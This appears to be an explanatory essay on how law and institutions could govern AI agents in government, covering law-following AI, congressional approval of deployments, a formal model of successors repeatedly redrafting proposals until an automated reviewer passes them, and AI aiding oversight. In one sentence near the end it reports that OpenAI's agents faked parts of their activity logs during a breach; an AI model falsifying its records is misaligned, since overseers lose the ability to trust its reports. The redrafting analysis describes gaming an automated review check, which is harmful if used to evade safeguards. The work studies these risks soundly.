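*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes building obedience to the law into AI agents. A law-following agent would refuse an illegal order, and would also refuse to use illegal means to carry out a lawful one. The paper contrasts it with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when a breach would get its master into trouble. The henchman is a version of Holmes's "bad man", who obeys the law only to avoid being punished himself.

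They give the example of a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the statute applies only to a "person", the medical staff believed the note, and the state may be immune.

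O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law could give AI agents duties without rights, since it already treats the two separately by giving young children rights but few duties. Where an offence requires intent, a court could ask whether the system had planned to bring about the result and avoided steps that would prevent it, without deciding whether the system had feelings.

Enforcing that duty is more difficult, since courts can't imprison software. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) questions whether sanctions will deter AI agents, whose motives may be very different from those of people or companies. The practical obligations would therefore fall on humans. Congress could require agencies to test whether an agent obeys the law before deploying it, and let courts cancel orders from agents that fail. The agent's duty would then serve mainly as the standard its builders must meet.

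An agent also needs a way to decide what the law is. The workshop's *Proceedings* ask whether it should follow a statute's literal text or its purpose. It could instead predict what a court would decide, but courts disagree, as two did when Anthropic sued the Pentagon. Most worryingly, the executive could tell its agents to accept whatever the president's lawyers conclude. James Comey was able to refuse to certify the surveillance programme in 2004 because he had his own view of the law, but an agent with those instructions would go ahead as soon as the president found a lawyer who approved.

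AI systems have become good at legal reasoning. GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. But O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that no current training method strongly guarantees that AI systems will obey the law. They also don't want perfect obedience, and expect even a law-following agent will sometimes need to break the law. An agent that never broke the law could not have enlarged the army for Lincoln in 1861.

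Developers also have a reason to wait for a statute before building in such refusals. Since the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic, training a model to refuse some tasks can get its maker designated a supply-chain risk. A company whose model refused only illegal tasks would have a better defence, but it would still have to persuade a court that its reading of the law was right.

### Asking Congress before a deployment

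The Senate confirms senior government officials, and a comparable rule could cover AI systems that do similar work. Rozenshtein suggests that Congress could require the executive to get its authorisation before deploying highly capable systems. In their research agenda, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask whether Congress should go further and approve individual systems for particular functions, and how its members could judge whether a system is safe.

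A Senate vote alone probably couldn't control AI deployments, because the Constitution lets the Senate confirm officers, and software is not an officer. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against legislative vetoes, which let one or both houses cancel executive decisions without the president's signature. That ruling suggests that Congress can't control AI deployments that way either. Congress could instead forbid agencies to spend money on certain systems until it passed a law approving them. A majority in either house could then stop a deployment by declining to pass that law, whereas stopping one today could take two-thirds of both houses to override a presidential veto.

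The main obstacle is enacting that rule, because the president could veto it and the incoming Democratic majorities are too small to override him. A president who accepted the rule could still interpret "highly capable" narrowly or classify the details. Developers also update their models often, so the system that Congress approved in January might behave differently by June. Legislators would have to vote again or trust the executive's word that the changes were minor.

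### A review system that the next government learns to exploit

These remedies give a well-meaning government clear rules for using AI, but a later government may have other aims. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, uses a three-stage formal model to examine this danger. First, lawmakers set safeguards, such as independent reviewers and quick appeals. Then a government under pressure to save money routes decisions through AI, with a standard review that passes or flags each proposed action. Finally, a new executive, who may be democratic or may want to escape democratic limits, inherits the software, the review criteria and the safeguards.

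Standard review catches plainly illegal acts because it leaves records and treats similar cases alike. It works less well when an action's legality is disputed. To use an ordinary regulator against political opponents, the successor would have to persuade many officials to cooperate, any of whom might object or leak. If the regulator relied on an automated reviewer, a few loyal staff could submit a proposal, see why the system flagged it, and redraft it until it passed.

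Suppose each draft has a one-in-1,000 chance of passing review, seriously weakening democratic checks, and lasting long enough to matter. With 20 drafts at each of 10 decision points, the chance that at least one draft does all three is 18 percent. With 100 decision points, it is 86 percent. A safeguard that allowed only five drafts at each of those 100 points would reduce the chance to 39 percent.

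Peterson combines this danger with the risk of open abuse. Let *F*₀ be the chance that an autocratic successor succeeds by openly breaking the rules, *x* the share of decisions that go through the system, and *s* how standardised the review is. The chance of succeeding through actions that pass review is 1 − e^(−μ), where μ = μ₀ + η*xs*. Here μ₀ is the risk without the system, and η is larger when safeguards are weaker. The chance that either route succeeds is 1 − (1 − *F*₀)e^(−μ).

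The table uses invented numbers, with μ₀ at zero, η*x* at 0.5, and *F*₀ equal to 0.6e^(−3*s*).

| Standardisation (*s*) | Open abuse succeeds | Abuse that passes review succeeds | Either succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 22% | 33% |
| 1 | 3% | 39% | 41% |

Some standardisation nearly halves the total risk, but full standardisation raises it again. In this example, the turning point is just under 0.5. If three times as many decisions went through the fully standardised system, the total risk would be 78 percent. These figures all assume an autocrat has already taken office. If the chance of that were 10 percent, the 41 percent risk would be about 4 percent when assessed beforehand.

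The reversal requires each further round of standardisation to deter a smaller amount of open abuse than the last, without shrinking the area of disputed legality too quickly. If clearer rules settled most of the disputes, the danger could disappear. The model also treats decision points as independent, although the same trick might work at many agencies that share software. Peterson derives these results mathematically rather than estimating them from government records. Researchers could test whether, as the model predicts, agencies with more standardised AI review take more actions that comply with procedure but provoke public dispute after a change of government.

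Logs that help outsiders detect abuse reduce the risk, so Peterson doesn't recommend keeping worse records. The risk increases when insiders get predictable feedback. A government could therefore keep the logs but limit redrafting, separate the reviewers from those who carry out decisions, and make harmful actions quick to reverse. These protections usually take longer to build than the AI system. After a crisis, a democratic government may also repair only part of a large system because restructuring it is too expensive.

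The successor's actions would also be hard to resist politically, because an action that has passed official review doesn't give opponents the shared signal that a plain breach gives them in Weingast's game.

### How AI could help Congress, courts and auditors

The same redrafting would leave a record. A human official can press colleagues in unrecorded conversations, but an AI review system could log all 20 versions of a proposal and why it flagged each one. Auditors with access to those logs might detect a pattern that no single decision revealed.

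Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, is more hopeful for a related reason. Courts already supervise agencies that know far more than judges do by making them give reasons and consider the evidence, and courts could demand the same of AI systems. Researchers may also be able to inspect a model's internal workings or the steps of its reasoning, which they can't do with a civil servant. Caputo mostly discusses AI that helps to govern other AI, but the argument applies to government agencies too. However, it depends on honest records, and OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs during the Hugging Face breach.

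AI might also narrow the information gap that Posner and Vermeule's case against legal checks depends on. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask whether government systems could send congressional committees real-time updates, answer subpoenas automatically, or report wrongdoing to Congress. AI might help legislators draft precise bills quickly after an abuse. If judges had expert AI tools of their own, they would have less reason to defer to the executive's expertise.

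Automatic compliance with court orders, one of the agenda's questions, would be useful in immigration detention. In Minnesota, the chief federal judge had to summon the acting head of ICE before the agency released one detainee. If the system managing detention files applied each release order as it arrived, judges would no longer have to pursue officials one by one.

So far these are research questions rather than deployments, and the executive has a head start over Congress. It runs more programmes that could use AI and can adopt a system on one person's decision, while members of Congress have to agree first. The executive also holds the records. Inspectors general can demand to see them, but Trump has shown how easily a president can dismiss inspectors. If only the president's staff can open the logs, even a complete set would mostly help them identify officials who had objected.
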